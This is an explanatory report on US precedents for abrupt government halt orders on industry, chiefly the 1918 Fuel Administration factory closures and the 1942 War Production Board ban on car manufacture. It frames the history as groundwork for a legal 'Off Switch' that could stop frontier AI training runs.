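# Precedents for governments abruptly halting domestic industrial activity

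## What a halt order is, and five ways of imposing one

A halt order is a binding government instruction to stop a lawful activity at once or within a short fixed time. Federal, state and county governments in the United States have issued such orders in war and in peace, for reasons that include a coal shortage, a virus, an oil spill and a pair of air crashes. The businesses ordered to stop have usually broken no law and were operating with the government's knowledge, often with its written approval. The lead time is the interval between the announcement of a halt and the moment the activity must stop. Most halts also come with exemptions, which allow a named firm or class of firms to carry on.

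People concerned about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, study these cases because some of them want governments to be able to stop a training run, the computation that produces an AI model and often lasts weeks or months. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues for building an "Off Switch" in advance, meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping AI development on demand. A similar case, involving finished models rather than a training run, occurred in June 2026, when a Commerce Department letter led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority plausible but wanted Congress to write a proper framework.

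### Seizures, fines, phase-outs and pauses

A halt order leaves a plant in its owner's hands but forbids the owner to use it. A seizure instead gives the government possession of a business, often to keep it running. In April 1952, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills because a strike was about to shut them during the Korean War.

Fines often enforce halts, so the two are easy to confuse. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft and airlines, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), exposed small businesses and individuals to a civil penalty of up to $13,333 for each forbidden flight. The halt was the prohibition on flying, which the fine helped enforce. A firm might pay a fine and carry on if the fine is small compared with a day's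 earnings, so it matters that an airline in breach also risked losing its operating certificate.

A phase-out gives an industry years to adjust and a halt order does not, though no exact number of weeks separates the two. The Environmental Protection Agency began cutting the lead in petrol in the 1970s, but selling leaded petrol for ordinary road vehicles did not become illegal until 1996. Refiners had time to rebuild and drivers had time to replace their cars. A halt order gives no such time, so nearly every halt leaves stranded stock and idle workers.

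In a voluntary pause, the firm stops without any binding instruction. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed a halt order on the driverless taxi company Waymo, barring its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well. Those pauses were voluntary, since the DMV's authority ends at the state line, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

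Many pauses fall between voluntary and ordered, because a company may stop when an official asks, knowing that an order could follow a refusal. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of the power to interrupt dangerous systems, gives the example of OpenAI, which delayed its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 at the government's request. OpenAI complied under protest, and the agreements behind the request were voluntary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has a standard document for such cases, the confirmatory action letter, which records steps a licence holder has agreed to take. Counting these episodes as obedience to halt orders makes compliance look better than the orders alone would suggest.

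### The five levers

The least direct way to stop a business is to deny it an input. In 1918 the US Fuel Administration, a wartime agency, closed factories across the eastern states by denying them fuel. A government using this method needs authority over the fuel but not over manufacturing as such, and it can often monitor a few suppliers instead of thousands of users. Perez finds the same advantage on the internet, where an order to one search engine can limit access to material on many sites at once. The drawback is that, without exemptions, a fuel cut-off stops hospital laundries as well as toy factories.

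A more direct method is to forbid production. The War Production Board, which directed American industry during the Second World War, issued limitation orders that restricted or forbade making a product or using materials for it. It ended civilian car manufacture this way in 1942. The limitation orders rested on priorities and allocation powers, which are statutory powers to rank purchase orders for scarce goods and decide who may use those goods. Because the ban covered the product, a manufacturer could not keep making cars even if it had its own steel.

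Officials halted factories in 1918 and 1942 because they wanted the coal, metal and labour for something else, not because they thought the factories dangerous. Where the worry is a hazard, governments have more often used licensing, under which some businesses may operate only with an agency's approval and the agency can suspend it. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX this way in 2019, through an emergency order of prohibition, which is an immediately effective order forbidding specified flights. A licensing agency is well placed to impose a halt because it already knows who the operators are, it employs people who understand the machines, and the operators will need its approval again next year. It also controls when operations resume. Perez observes that the FAA reopened the MAX fleet on proof of repair and never fixed a date in advance. But suspending approval cannot halt a business that never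 needed permission to operate.

A government can close premises even when the business has no licence to suspend. In 2020, state governors and county health officers shut shops, offices and factories under COVID-19 orders. Because such an order applies to a place, its effect depends on whether the work can be done elsewhere. An accountancy firm could comply and keep working by sending its staff home with laptops, which a car plant could not do.

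The fifth way is for the government to suspend work on property it leases out. The Department of the Interior leases tracts of seabed to energy companies and can suspend work on them, as it did with deepwater drilling in 2010 and offshore wind farms in 2025. Unlike a grounded airline, a leaseholder has a contract with the government, which it has usually paid for, so it can argue that the government has broken that contract.

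These categories partly overlap. A drilling company needs permits as well as a lease, and a factory that closed for lack of fuel could also have closed under an order against its product. The method still matters because it determines which official can act, which law a court will apply, and how many firms the government has to monitor.

### The law behind a halt

A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it by statute, while the president also has those the Constitution confers. The usual example is Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which Congress had not authorised. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, that he could not keep them. An official who wants to stop a business therefore has to find a statute that allows it, and statutes differ greatly in how much one official can do alone.

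Aviation law gives regulators some of the broadest powers to halt activity. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA Administrator can respond to an emergency by issuing orders immediately, "with or without notice" and without the usual rulemaking procedure, and can therefore ground an entire aircraft type nationwide. A federal workplace inspector has far less power. Perez notes that an inspector who finds workers in imminent danger can only inform the employer and the employees and recommend that the Secretary of Labor ask a court to step in, so stopping even one lethal machine may require a court order. Under the Clean Air Act, which falls between the two, the environmental regulator can sue for an immediate stop and, where a lawsuit is not practicable, issue its own order for up to sixty days.

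US states have a different source of authority, the police power, which is their general power to protect public health, safety and welfare. The reference entry *Police Power* (2006) lists it among the powers that the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states, and adds that the federal government has no general power of this kind. The federal government can still achieve many of the same results through the powers it does have, especially those over taxing, spending and interstate commerce. It can also use its war powers, and in *Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries* (1919) the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on liquor as a war measure. According to Justia's *Federal Police Power*, Justice Louis Brandeis conceded that the United States lacks the police power but saw nothing wrong with using a federal power in a way that resembles it.

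A governor can use an ordinary public-health statute to close every bar in the state because bars are spreading disease. A president who wanted to close every bar in the country would have to tie the closure to commerce, war or some other federal power, and would also need an act of Congress that covered it.

The Constitution's guarantee of due process normally requires the government to give people a hearing before depriving them of property, but emergencies are a long-standing exception. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors stop a dangerous surface coal mine immediately, with a hearing for the operator afterwards. Perez finds similar agency stop orders in almost every field of regulation, issued without a judge's approval and subject to review only later.

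An immediately effective order from the NRC binds a licence holder before any hearing, so the licence holder bears the burden of delay. Under the NRC's rule, eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, the Commission must state the violation or hazard behind the order. It may make the order effective at once if public health, safety or interest requires that, or if the violation was wilful. The licence holder ordinarily has twenty days to answer under oath, and may demand a hearing.

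The licence holder may also file a quicker motion against the immediate effect alone, with evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". NRC staff then have five days to reply and must persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports the order. The presiding officer cannot suspend the order while considering the motion, and a ruling for the licence holder has no effect until the Commission acts on it. A reactor can therefore stay shut throughout the dispute over whether it should have been shut.

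A firm that cannot persuade the agency can ask a court to let it reopen or to award it compensation. An injunction is a court order requiring someone, including a government agency, to act or to stop acting, and a firm that wins one against a halt can go back to work. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction before a full trial if the firm shows that it will probably win, that it is likely to suffer harm a later judgment could not repair, and that fairness and the public interest favour it. Perez cites the Supreme Court's ruling that a mere possibility of such harm is not enough. An injunction may protect the firm only partly, because it applies only to the measure it names. After a judge blocked the 2010 drilling moratorium, the Interior Department withdrew it and issued another to the same effect.

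A taking is government action that deprives an owner of property to such an extent that the Fifth Amendment requires payment. If an owner proves a taking, the halt order stands and the Treasury pays, frequently years later. Firms that seek an injunction argue that the government had no right to stop them, while those that seek compensation generally accept that it did and argue about who should bear the cost.

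### Comparing one halt with another

Nine questions bring out most of what separates one halt from the next:

- What triggered the order?
- Who signed it, and under what law?
- How long was the lead time?
- Who had an exemption?
- What penalty did a firm face for carrying on?
- Did firms comply?
- What did the courts do?
- How long did the halt last?
- Did it achieve its purpose?

The final question is the hardest, and good answers to the others do not settle it, because officials may not get the coal or safety they wanted even if every firm obeys. Lead time also needs some care, since "immediately" is rarely literal. For example, the FAA's 2019 order let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

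California's order to Waymo is small and recent, but it covers most of the list. Two incidents triggered it. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV modified the company's deployment permit on 11 November after finding "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo could still operate on city streets and test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The pressure to comply came from the permit itself, and Waymo also had the example of its rival Cruise, whose permits California suspended in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

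Waymo went further than the order required and said it was working with the DMV to resume. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it has given no timetable. The company's record that year is a reason to doubt that the halt will achieve its purpose. Waymo had already taken its cars off the freeways in May over the same fault, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. It returned to the freeways later in the year, and by November its cars were driving into closed lanes again.

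## Denying fuel: the 1918 order that closed eastern factories

On Friday 18 January 1918, factories across the eastern half of the United States closed because Harry Garfield, head of the federal Fuel Administration, had forbidden them to burn fuel. Garfield was a college president and an old friend of President Woodrow Wilson, who had appointed him to run the new agency five months earlier.

### The winter coal crisis

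Much of the coal people needed that winter had already been mined but was stuck in railway cars. *The Wilsonians As War Managers* (Johnson, 1977) quotes Garfield complaining on Christmas Eve that thousands of loaded cars were standing on the tracks while coal bins were empty. The 1914-1918-online encyclopedia entry *Garfield, Harry Augustus* also blames distribution rather than supply.

Johnson thinks the government had damaged supply as well. In June 1917 mine owners met in Washington at the government's invitation and agreed to charge no more than about $3 a ton. Newton Baker, the secretary of war, denounced the price as exorbitant, and in August Wilson set it at $2. Buyers had delayed orders while they waited for the cut, and the least efficient mines could not cover their costs at the new price. In 1916 output had jumped by 8.5 million tons between July and August as customers stocked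 up for winter. Over the same months in 1917 it rose by less than a million tons, then fell in September.

The winter of 1917–18 was the coldest in fifty years. In one December week 263 New Yorkers died of pneumonia, and ice beside Staten Island trapped thirty-two barges, each carrying 500 tons of coal. Wilson took over the railways on 26 December and put them under William McAdoo, the treasury secretary. McAdoo gave coal priority, but two January blizzards stopped trains across the Midwest. By the middle of the month more than a hundred ships could not sail for lack of fuel, while the Allies in Europe waited for food and munitions.

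### The Lever Act's fuel powers

Garfield's authority came from the Lever Act of 10 August 1917, in which the U.S. Congress (1917) let the president fix the price of coal and coke and regulate their production, shipment and distribution "among dealers and consumers". A general clause let him issue any orders essential to carrying out the Act. Anyone who knowingly broke a coal regulation faced a fine of up to $5,000, two years in prison, or both, and each transaction was a separate offence. Wilson passed these powers to Garfield by executive order on 23 August.

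The coal clause does not mention closing factories. Garfield used his power to distribute coal to decide who could work, and some in Congress thought he had gone too far. Senator Smith of Michigan complained that Congress had never meant to grant such authority. The Act promised just compensation when the government took over supplies or a plant, but Garfield took over neither.

### The decision, 16 and 17 January

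An aide whom Garfield had sent to Boston and New York reported on 16 January that the situation called for extreme measures. That day Garfield told Baker what he intended, and Baker warned him that it "would loose a whirlwind". Baker nevertheless arranged a secret meeting at the White House that afternoon, where Garfield presented the plan to Wilson and the navy secretary, Josephus Daniels. They made small changes to protect the navy's fuel and other war work. At Wilson's suggestion, Garfield cleared the plan with McAdoo, then hurried back to his office to announce the closure before reporters learned of it. His lawyers could not finish the order in time, so he released a summary.

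Manufacturers learned from a summary on Wednesday evening that they would have to close on Friday, little more than a day later. The full text came out only about six hours before the first closed day began.

On Thursday the Senate adopted a resolution by Senator Gilbert Hitchcock of Nebraska asking Garfield to delay the order for five days so that senators could hear protests and investigate (Congressional Record, 1918). Johnson gives the vote as 57 to 19, but the party figures in his footnote add up to 50 to 19, which is also the count in the Harrisburg Telegraph's *Local Munition Plants May Resume Operations at Once* (1918). The resolution was only a request, so Garfield was free to ignore it.

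Garfield signed the order shortly before six o'clock. In Johnson's account the Senate's messenger arrived minutes later, but The Houston Post's *Garfield Explains Why Fuel Mandate Is Essential Now* (1918) reports that Garfield told the vice president he had issued the order at 5:44 and received the resolution at 6:30. Hitchcock objected in the Senate that someone had telephoned the resolution to Garfield, who had every chance to know that it was about to pass.

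### What the order forbade

The order, printed in full in the Omaha Daily Bee's *Fuel Conservation Order in Effect Despite Request of U.S. Senate for Delay* (1918), covered every state east of the Mississippi, plus all of Louisiana and Minnesota. It barred manufacturers from burning fuel or using power that came from fuel from 18 to 22 January and on the nine Mondays from 28 January to 25 March. Since 20 January was a Sunday, a typical factory stood to lose thirteen working days. Shops, offices, theatres and bars faced a lighter rule that denied them heat on ten Mondays starting on 21 January.

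The order included exemptions. Plants that would be seriously damaged if they went cold could burn enough fuel to prevent that, and makers of perishable food could keep operating. Newspapers could print, but on Mondays they could print only what they would on a public holiday. Banks, doctors and dentists could heat their offices.

Garfield's order withheld deliveries and also forbade factories to burn coal already in their own yards. He told the Senate that otherwise some firms making unimportant goods would keep running because they happened to have coal, while firms making essential goods shut. The ban on burning meant officials had to watch thousands of factories instead of a few hundred coal dealers. When some factories considered working on Sundays to make up for the lost Mondays, he threatened to cut off their coal supply.

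The Fuel Administration had no control over water power, which mattered a good deal in the South. Asheville's mills ran as usual on hydroelectricity, and the fuel administrator for North Carolina did not expect the order to affect many men or industries. An order cutting grid power to data centres would have a similar gap at sites with their own generators.

### Rulings and exemptions

Garfield had closed everything to avoid arguing over which industries were essential, reasoning that a general closure would put them all "on an equal footing". Within hours, his staff were arguing over this by telegram. *First of the Five Fuelless Days Finds the Greatest Confusion*, a newspaper report from 18 January, describes an office that could not keep track of the queries, let alone answer them. The same kind of business closed in one state and stayed open in the next. Officials refused to publish a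 new list of exempt industries, fearing that it would bring more demands, then changed their minds the same afternoon.

By the end of that day the list of exempt firms had passed a thousand. It included most of the big steel plants and many car factories, though these firms could work only on government contracts. Garfield's office had telegraphed exemptions to most war contractors on Thursday night, but few of the telegrams arrived in time, and the great majority of those plants closed with the rest. *Fuel Administrator Defends Action, but Washington Still Seethes With Criticism and Protest* (1918) reports that the Fuel Administration denied exempting makers of army uniforms and tent cloth, yet both goods were on the list it released that day.

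Confusion kept some factories shut even though the government wanted them open. Around Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, Bethlehem Steel's Steelton plant and the Central Iron & Steel mills got permission to keep running if they worked at full capacity on steel plate for ships, but Central could not bring all its workers back until Monday. Workers at the Hercules Powder Company had begun planning visits to relatives when word came from Washington that their explosives plants were exempt.

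### Who closed, and who did not

Most firms obeyed the order. The Fuel Administration reported general observance on the first day, with a few violations that it blamed mostly on misunderstanding, and said it would ask the Justice Department to investigate. Two days later The Wilmington Morning Star's *Second Day of Restricted Use of Fuel Brings Marked Change* (1918) reported almost complete cooperation. Both reports relied on messages sent to the agency that had issued the order, so they probably overstate compliance. Local reports confirm that the stoppage was large. About 500,000 people were idle in Chicago and 30,000 in Richmond, Virginia, while Sangamon County History's *Fuel crisis shutdown, 1918* gives 7,000 for Springfield, Illinois.

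*With Few Exceptions Important Industrial Firms Comply With Garfield Edict* describes how some Philadelphia employers closed while others kept working as they sought exemptions. The saw maker Disston laid off 3,500 people, and six large breweries stopped brewing. The Baldwin Locomotive Works, with about 20,000 men, stayed open while its managers appealed to Washington, and received permission the same day. About six hundred manufacturers had applied to the state fuel administrator, William Potter, for exemptions. Roughly half of them kept working while they waited for an answer, arguing that their materials and half-finished goods would otherwise spoil. Potter threatened to prosecute firms that ignored the order but would not say whether he would prosecute those with appeals pending. Because the closure lasted only five days, a pending application could be almost as useful as an exemption,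 though the firm risked prosecution.

Patriotism secured some of the compliance that might otherwise have required penalties. Johnson finds that opposition weakened once people knew Wilson was behind the order. In New York, loud protests gave way to pledges of loyalty on the first morning. South Carolina's lower house voted down a resolution asking Garfield to rescind the order, and the Atlanta chamber of commerce endorsed it. The ban also had a known end date, which must have made it easier to accept.

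Some of the best-known acts of resistance broke no rule. Governor Charles Whitman of New York called the decision "unnecessary and unwise" and would not close the state's banks, but the order exempted banks and Garfield had only requested their closure. The New York Stock Exchange stayed open without heat on the Monday, with traders in overcoats and assistants working by candlelight. This was lawful because Garfield had banned heating, not trading. The more serious defiance came from within his own organisation. Johnson records that a Southern fuel administrator sabotaged the plan, but does not name him or explain how he did it. Garfield relied on state officials to interpret the order and grant relief, so a hostile one could undo much of it without any factory breaking the law.

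### Lost wages

Garfield asked employers to keep paying their workers, but the order gave him no power to make them. In Philadelphia, the hat maker Stetson promised 4,800 people full pay for the five days, though not for the later Mondays, and the Cutter electrical company did the same for all 1,000 people it had laid off. Disston paid nothing, and neither did the Eddystone ammunition works, which had sent home 3,000 to 4,000 men. In Chicago, some firms offered full pay and others half, while factories that paid by the piece said it was impracticable to pay people for not working. Johnson puts the number who lost wages at 1.5 million. That is probably too low, since the Harrisburg Telegraph reported two million people idle for the five days in Pennsylvania alone, and most of them had no offer of pay.

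### Seventeen more ships

New York's longshoremen normally loaded coal onto twelve ships a day. During the five-day closure they averaged 15.4, or seventeen extra ships in total. Some of that increase would probably have happened anyway, because McAdoo had already declared a "Freight Moving Week" from 14 January and pooled trucks to speed unloading, and Garfield had arranged for the Atlantic ports to share tugs and barges. Johnson judged that railway congestion in the East eased only slightly. Garfield later credited the order with helping 480 ships to sail, 369 of them carrying munitions and other war supplies, but neither he nor George Creel, who ran the publicity campaign on his behalf, ever produced a list of the ships.

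The Black Diamond, a coal trade journal, estimated that the closure saved 3,456,000 tons of coal. Garfield suspended the Monday closures in the second week of February, after three or four of the planned ten.

### Testing the $4.3 billion estimate

Critics compared the coal saved with the country's losses. An estimate made for the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad put lost wages and production in eighteen cities at $4.3 billion. Johnson divides this by the tons of coal saved and gets $1,256.94 a ton. He adds that even a $1 billion loss would come to $289.35 a ton.

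The wage part of the railroad's estimate is not believable. Newspapers printed much smaller figures at the time, together with the number of people idle:

| Place | Source | Lost wages | Workers idle | Loss per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Railroad estimate, in Johnson | $313 million | 500,000 | $626 |
| Chicago | *First of the Five Fuelless Days Finds the Greatest Confusion* | $17 million | 500,000 | $34 |
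| Pennsylvania | Harrisburg Telegraph | $114 million | 2 million, falling to 1.5 million on Mondays | about $57 |

The newspapers' figures cover the whole planned closure. Spread over thirteen working days, the railroad's Chicago figure works out to a daily wage of $48 for an ordinary worker, compared with about $2.60 for the newspaper's Chicago figure and about $5.30 for the Pennsylvania figure. The railroad also put the wage loss in Philadelphia at $138 million, more than the Harrisburg Telegraph reported for the entire state.

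Its total also counts wages twice, because it adds lost wages to lost production, and the value of a factory's output already includes its workers' wages. Some of the output it counts as lost was only delayed. The National Boot and Shoe Manufacturers' Association, for instance, advised its members to do six days' work in five.

Johnson cites a better estimate in a footnote. In February the New York Times calculated that each dollar's worth of coal saved had cost $9 in wages and $23 in production. At the government's price of about $2.45 a ton for soft coal at the mine, this comes to roughly $78 a ton, or $270 million in all. Including freight charges would raise both numbers, and correcting for the double counting would lower them. By this estimate the closure cost a few hundred million dollars, which is still a very high price for the coal.

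### Would a freight embargo have done?

Garfield replied that anyone who measured the order by unsold merchandise and idle men had failed "to understand the crisis". He had wanted to clear the railways so that coal could reach the ports, and closed factories would put no freight on the tracks. In his letter to the Senate on the first day of the closure, he had already listed three aims: coal for households, fuel for ships and relief of the congestion at the docks. But if shipping was the main aim, seventeen extra sailings from New York in five days was a modest return for closing half the country's industry.

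Johnson calls the shutdown "an unnecessarily radical measure" with unconscionably high costs. For the alternative he relies on Coal Age, the mining industry's journal, which argued that an extensive embargo on all freight except coal would have cleared the congestion. Coal Age was in dispute with the administration over prices, but Garfield's own officials also favoured an embargo. Garfield controlled fuel but not the railways, so he restricted fuel instead. The railways were under McAdoo, who publicly rejected an embargo on the day the factories closed and predicted that the congestion would clear within a few weeks.

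He also believed that an embargo alone would not be enough, because factories would keep burning coal and would use any delay to stockpile supplies. Johnson does not really answer this, and his own footnotes complicate his argument. McAdoo ordered an embargo on general freight, sparing food and fuel, on 23 January, the day after the five-day closure ended. The crisis eased over the following weeks, but the weather was also getting warmer, so it is uncertain how much the embargo helped. The railroad estimate greatly overstates the shutdown's cost, but the case against the shutdown holds even at a few hundred million dollars, because the government had a cheaper measure available and used it five days late.

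In February McAdoo and Garfield also introduced a zoning system, which stopped long-distance coal shipments to places that had mines nearby. That freed railway cars without closing anything, and coal output set a new record every month until the armistice.

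## Forbidding production: how the War Production Board ended car manufacture in 1942

On 20 January 1942 Donald Nelson, chairman of the War Production Board, ordered American manufacturers to stop making passenger cars and light trucks from 1 February. President Franklin Roosevelt had set up the board four days earlier. Garfield's fuel order had left his staff to decide, factory by factory, which could keep operating, but Nelson's order banned the products outright, and the board had fewer than a dozen carmakers to monitor.

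### From ranking orders to forbidding them

Nelson's power to stop car production came from section 2(a) of a defence procurement Act of 28 June 1940; Congress never passed a law against making cars. At first, section 2(a) only let the president give Army and Navy orders priority over private and export orders. Under such a priority, a steel mill with orders from the Navy and from Buick had to fill the Navy's first. On 31 May 1941 Congress also let the president allocate any material that defence needs would make scarce, as he thought the public interest required. This was a much larger power because it could leave civilian customers with nothing, whereas a priority only made them wait.

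The Second War Powers Act of 27 March 1942 extended the power from materials to facilities and made wilful violation a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The car ban had taken effect eight weeks earlier, so Nelson stopped the country's largest manufacturing industry under a statute that itself set no criminal penalty for making a car.

Roosevelt delegated these powers by executive order. An order in January 1941 created the Office of Production Management, and another that August created a second agency to decide between military and civilian claims on materials. The War Production Board replaced both, according to the Online Books Page. By the end of 1942, a typical Board order in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, ended by citing section 2(a), both amendments and three executive orders on the Board's powers.

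The government issued the car ban partway through this change. The Federal Register (1942) prints the January text as Supplementary General Limitation Order L-2-g. Nelson signed it as Director of Priorities, a post in the agency he was replacing, and cited only the older executive orders. The Board kept the ban in force as its own.

It is debatable whether a power to allocate materials includes a power to forbid a product. A ban on building cars is also a decision about who gets the steel, rubber and chromium they use, but L-2-g applied even to a firm that needed no new materials. The carmakers appear never to have tested the question in court. Congress later reused much of section 2(a) in the Defense Production Act of 1950.

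### What a limitation order contained

The War Production Board's *Priorities Orders in Force* (1942) explains the letters the Board used to classify its orders. M orders governed the distribution of materials, P orders gave favoured manufacturers higher priority, E orders covered machine tools, and L orders limited the production of particular goods, mostly consumer durables. The L-2 series covered passenger cars.

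A limitation order began with definitions, which could have large consequences. Trucks with a gross weight of 9,000 pounds or more counted as medium or heavy. Their makers were allowed to build 53,435 in February 1942, about 15 per cent more than a year before, while production of light trucks stopped along with that of cars. When the government froze sales of new cars, some dealers hoped to sell their demonstrators as used. The Office for Emergency Management's *Victory* (1942), a weekly bulletin for the war agencies, clarified that every 1942 model counted as new regardless of mileage, as did any older car with less than 1,000 miles on it.

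The orders then set quotas, usually monthly. Early truck orders set them as a percentage of a firm's output in an earlier period, and later ones gave a number of vehicles. A quota could fall in steps until a cut-off date ended production. Most limitation orders also let a firm appeal in writing to Washington on grounds of exceptional hardship.

Order P-107, which helped makers of truck parts to get materials, appeared in the same issue of the gazette as the car ban and shows the paperwork involved. Firms using the order had to keep copies of the relevant purchase orders for two years, separate from their other files and available to government inspectors. By the fifteenth of each month they had to report what they had ordered under it and what stock they held. Anyone who wilfully broke the order or falsified the records could lose all further deliveries of any material under allocation. The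 government could also recommend prosecution under the ordinary criminal law on false statements.

Large manufacturers had more to fear from losing their materials than from a fine. A $10,000 fine would hardly have affected General Motors, but losing its allocations of steel, copper and aluminium would have stopped all its plants, including those doing military work.

### Resistance before Pearl Harbor

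Carmakers had accepted defence contracts since 1940, but they preferred to fill them in new plants, often built with public money, and to keep making cars on their existing lines. In December 1940 Walter Reuther, an official of the United Automobile Workers, published a plan to build 500 fighter planes a day on idle machinery in car factories. The manufacturers answered that tools designed for car parts could not work to the tolerances an aircraft needed. They also did not want to share control of production with a union, as the plan proposed. The government did not adopt the plan.

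William Knudsen, who ran the Office of Production Management with the union leader Sidney Hillman, had been president of General Motors until 1940. He preferred persuading his old colleagues to giving them orders. In July 1941 Leon Henderson, who was responsible for prices and civilian supply, called for car output to be halved. Knudsen's office and the industry settled instead on a smaller cut that would deepen over the following months.

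Carmakers could make a lot of money by not converting to war production. Defence wages meant people could afford cars, and Mac's Motor City Garage's *The Year in Cars 1942* puts 1941 output at over 3.6 million vehicles, a level the industry did not reach again until 1949. A firm that converted early would also have lost customers to those that did not. Appeals to individual companies could do little about these incentives, but a ban on the whole industry removed them.

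The technical objection had some merit. According to *The Auto Industry Goes to War*, an answer to a reader's question on a history teaching site, crews in 1942 had to use jackhammers to free the big machines from their foundations, and many of the dies went for salvage. The factories often ended up using different machines from the ones Reuther had wanted to use. But the industry already had the buildings, managers and workers to handle more war contracts than it had been given. Before Pearl Harbor it had $2.5 billion of war production scheduled for 1942, and in January the government asked for more than twice that.

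### From quotas to a ban

Order L-2 set the first car quotas on 13 September 1941, and Nelson's office tightened them in October, November and December. An October order banned bright metal trim to save chromium and similar metals. The quota for January 1942, fixed in October, was 204,848 cars, 51 per cent below January 1941. After Pearl Harbor, officials halved that quota, but on 5 January they restored it so that manufacturers could use up parts they had already made.

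The government stopped car sales before it stopped production. On 1 January it forbade dealers to sell new cars or deliver those already under contract, a freeze that was due to expire on 15 January. On 5 January officials met the manufacturers and unions in Washington and told them to expect non-military car and light truck production to end around 31 January.

More than 400 dealers complained to the House Small Business Committee. A Chicago dealers' representative told it that the 451 dealers in Cook County might be out of business in thirty days. The Board's list shows that Nelson's office extended the freeze on sales on 14 January, moving its expiry from 15 January to 2 February. *Government Bans U.S. Auto Production* (1942), an account drawn from newspapers of the time, misreads these dates as a delay to the production ban caused by the protest. The sales freeze was extended despite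 the dealers' complaints, although officials promised help and Congress passed a relief law for them later that year. The separate freeze on truck sales was extended three more times by early March.

The production ban, order L-2-g, came on 20 January and was only three paragraphs long. From 1 February it barred producers from making passenger cars "either for civilian or for military use or for export", with or without tyres, whatever contracts they had signed. The order mentioned tyres because some manufacturers had asked to go on building cars without them. Nelson said in the United Press Association's *War Industries* that the ban included military cars because the new cars already in storage, together with January's output, would meet every foreseeable military need.

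The announcement gave manufacturers twelve days' notice, but they had known the date since 5 January and had been under shrinking quotas since September. Garfield had given factories little more than a day's notice.

### The last cars

Writers have put the end of car production on various dates between 31 January and 22 February 1942, most of which come from the terms of the War Production Board's order. The order made 31 January the last day of ordinary production. A producer that had not finished its January quota by then could apply for permission to complete it in February, but no permission could extend past 10 February.

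The factories closed within that window. *January 31, 1942*, an automotive history page, dates the last Chryslers, Plymouths and Studebakers to that day. Time reported that all of Chrysler's, Chevrolet's and Pontiac's lines had stopped and that the others would "dribble along for another week or ten days". Ford was one of them. The Henry Ford's *Workers Celebrate Last Ford V-8 Car Made for the Duration* describes a photograph of workers with that car on 10 February, which seems to conflict with the claim in *January 31, 1942* that the last Ford left the factory on 2 February.

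The Board granted one special exemption, to General Motors' Cadillac division for ambulance chassis, and that also ended on 10 February. The Board's list of orders runs to 6 March and includes no later extension.

That rules out 22 February, the date given in *The Auto Industry Goes to War*, as the end of lawful production. *January 31, 1942* gives 22 February as the date of a count of about 520,000 unsold cars, which was probably mistaken for the date of the last car. Defense Media Network's *Automobile Factories Switched to War Production As America Entered World War II* says Henderson ordered Detroit to stop on 4 January. Henderson did say that month that the government had authorised no cars beyond the January quota, but Nelson issued the binding order.

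The government reserved the 520,000 cars for rationed sale to drivers it considered essential, such as doctors and police officers. Dealers held about 450,000 new cars when the freeze began, and the January quota allowed up to 204,848 more. The total is well over 520,000, so many cars must have left the pool in the meantime, presumably to government buyers and customers with earlier contracts. By April 1944 only 30,000 remained.

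### Why the carmakers obeyed

The plants had military work to move to, and this probably mattered more than anything else. At the January meeting the government asked the industry to speed up about $4.5 billion of military orders it already held and offered it another $5 billion. The union and the companies pledged to cooperate, and a joint committee on conversion included Edsel Ford, the president of General Motors and Reuther. Nelson had a study showing that the country could meet Roosevelt's targets for 1942, among them 60,000 aircraft and 45,000 tanks, only if many peacetime factories changed over. A manufacturer that obeyed could expect to be busy again within months, with the government as its customer. In the meantime, Chrysler expected 40,000 people to be idle and General Motors 120,000, though Ernest Kanzler, the official in charge of converting the industry, predicted 600,000 war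 jobs in Detroit by the end of the year. Roosevelt asked Congress for $300 million to pay workers who lost their jobs in the changeover about 60 per cent of their wages for up to six months.

Manufacturers could not have kept making cars for long even without the ban. Cars had been taking 51 per cent of the country's malleable iron and 75 per cent of its plate glass, according to the blog World War Two Daily's *February 10, 1942* (2019). Rubber was an even bigger problem, because Japan was overrunning the places it came from. After December nobody could buy a new tyre without a certificate, and a tyre company could supply a vehicle factory only with written approval from the Director of Priorities, Nelson, who had also issued the ban on cars. To defy him, a firm would have needed to obtain large quantities of tyres, steel and chromium outside the system without being noticed.

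Carmakers could not have hidden production either, because three companies made most of the cars and their plants were among the largest buildings in the country. Officials did not need to rely on state administrators and telegrams from strangers, as Garfield had.

The ban also treated competitors alike. Ford lost its car sales in the same fortnight as Chevrolet, so neither had to fear losing customers to the other. The companies advertised throughout the war to keep their names before the public, which suggests they were thinking a good deal about the postwar market. The Board kept some control over how they prepared for it. In the autumn of 1944 it let Ford, Chrysler, Nash and the Fisher Body division of General Motors begin preliminary work on experimental cars, provided they used only planning engineers and technicians and stayed within limits on labour and materials.

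It is hard to say how much each of these factors mattered, because they all pushed in the same direction, as did patriotism after Pearl Harbor. The best evidence comes from 1941, when carmakers had a very good year even though the war contracts and some of the shortages already existed. Voluntary conversion had not got far before Pearl Harbor and the ban, but the two came within two months of each other, so the record cannot cleanly separate their effects.

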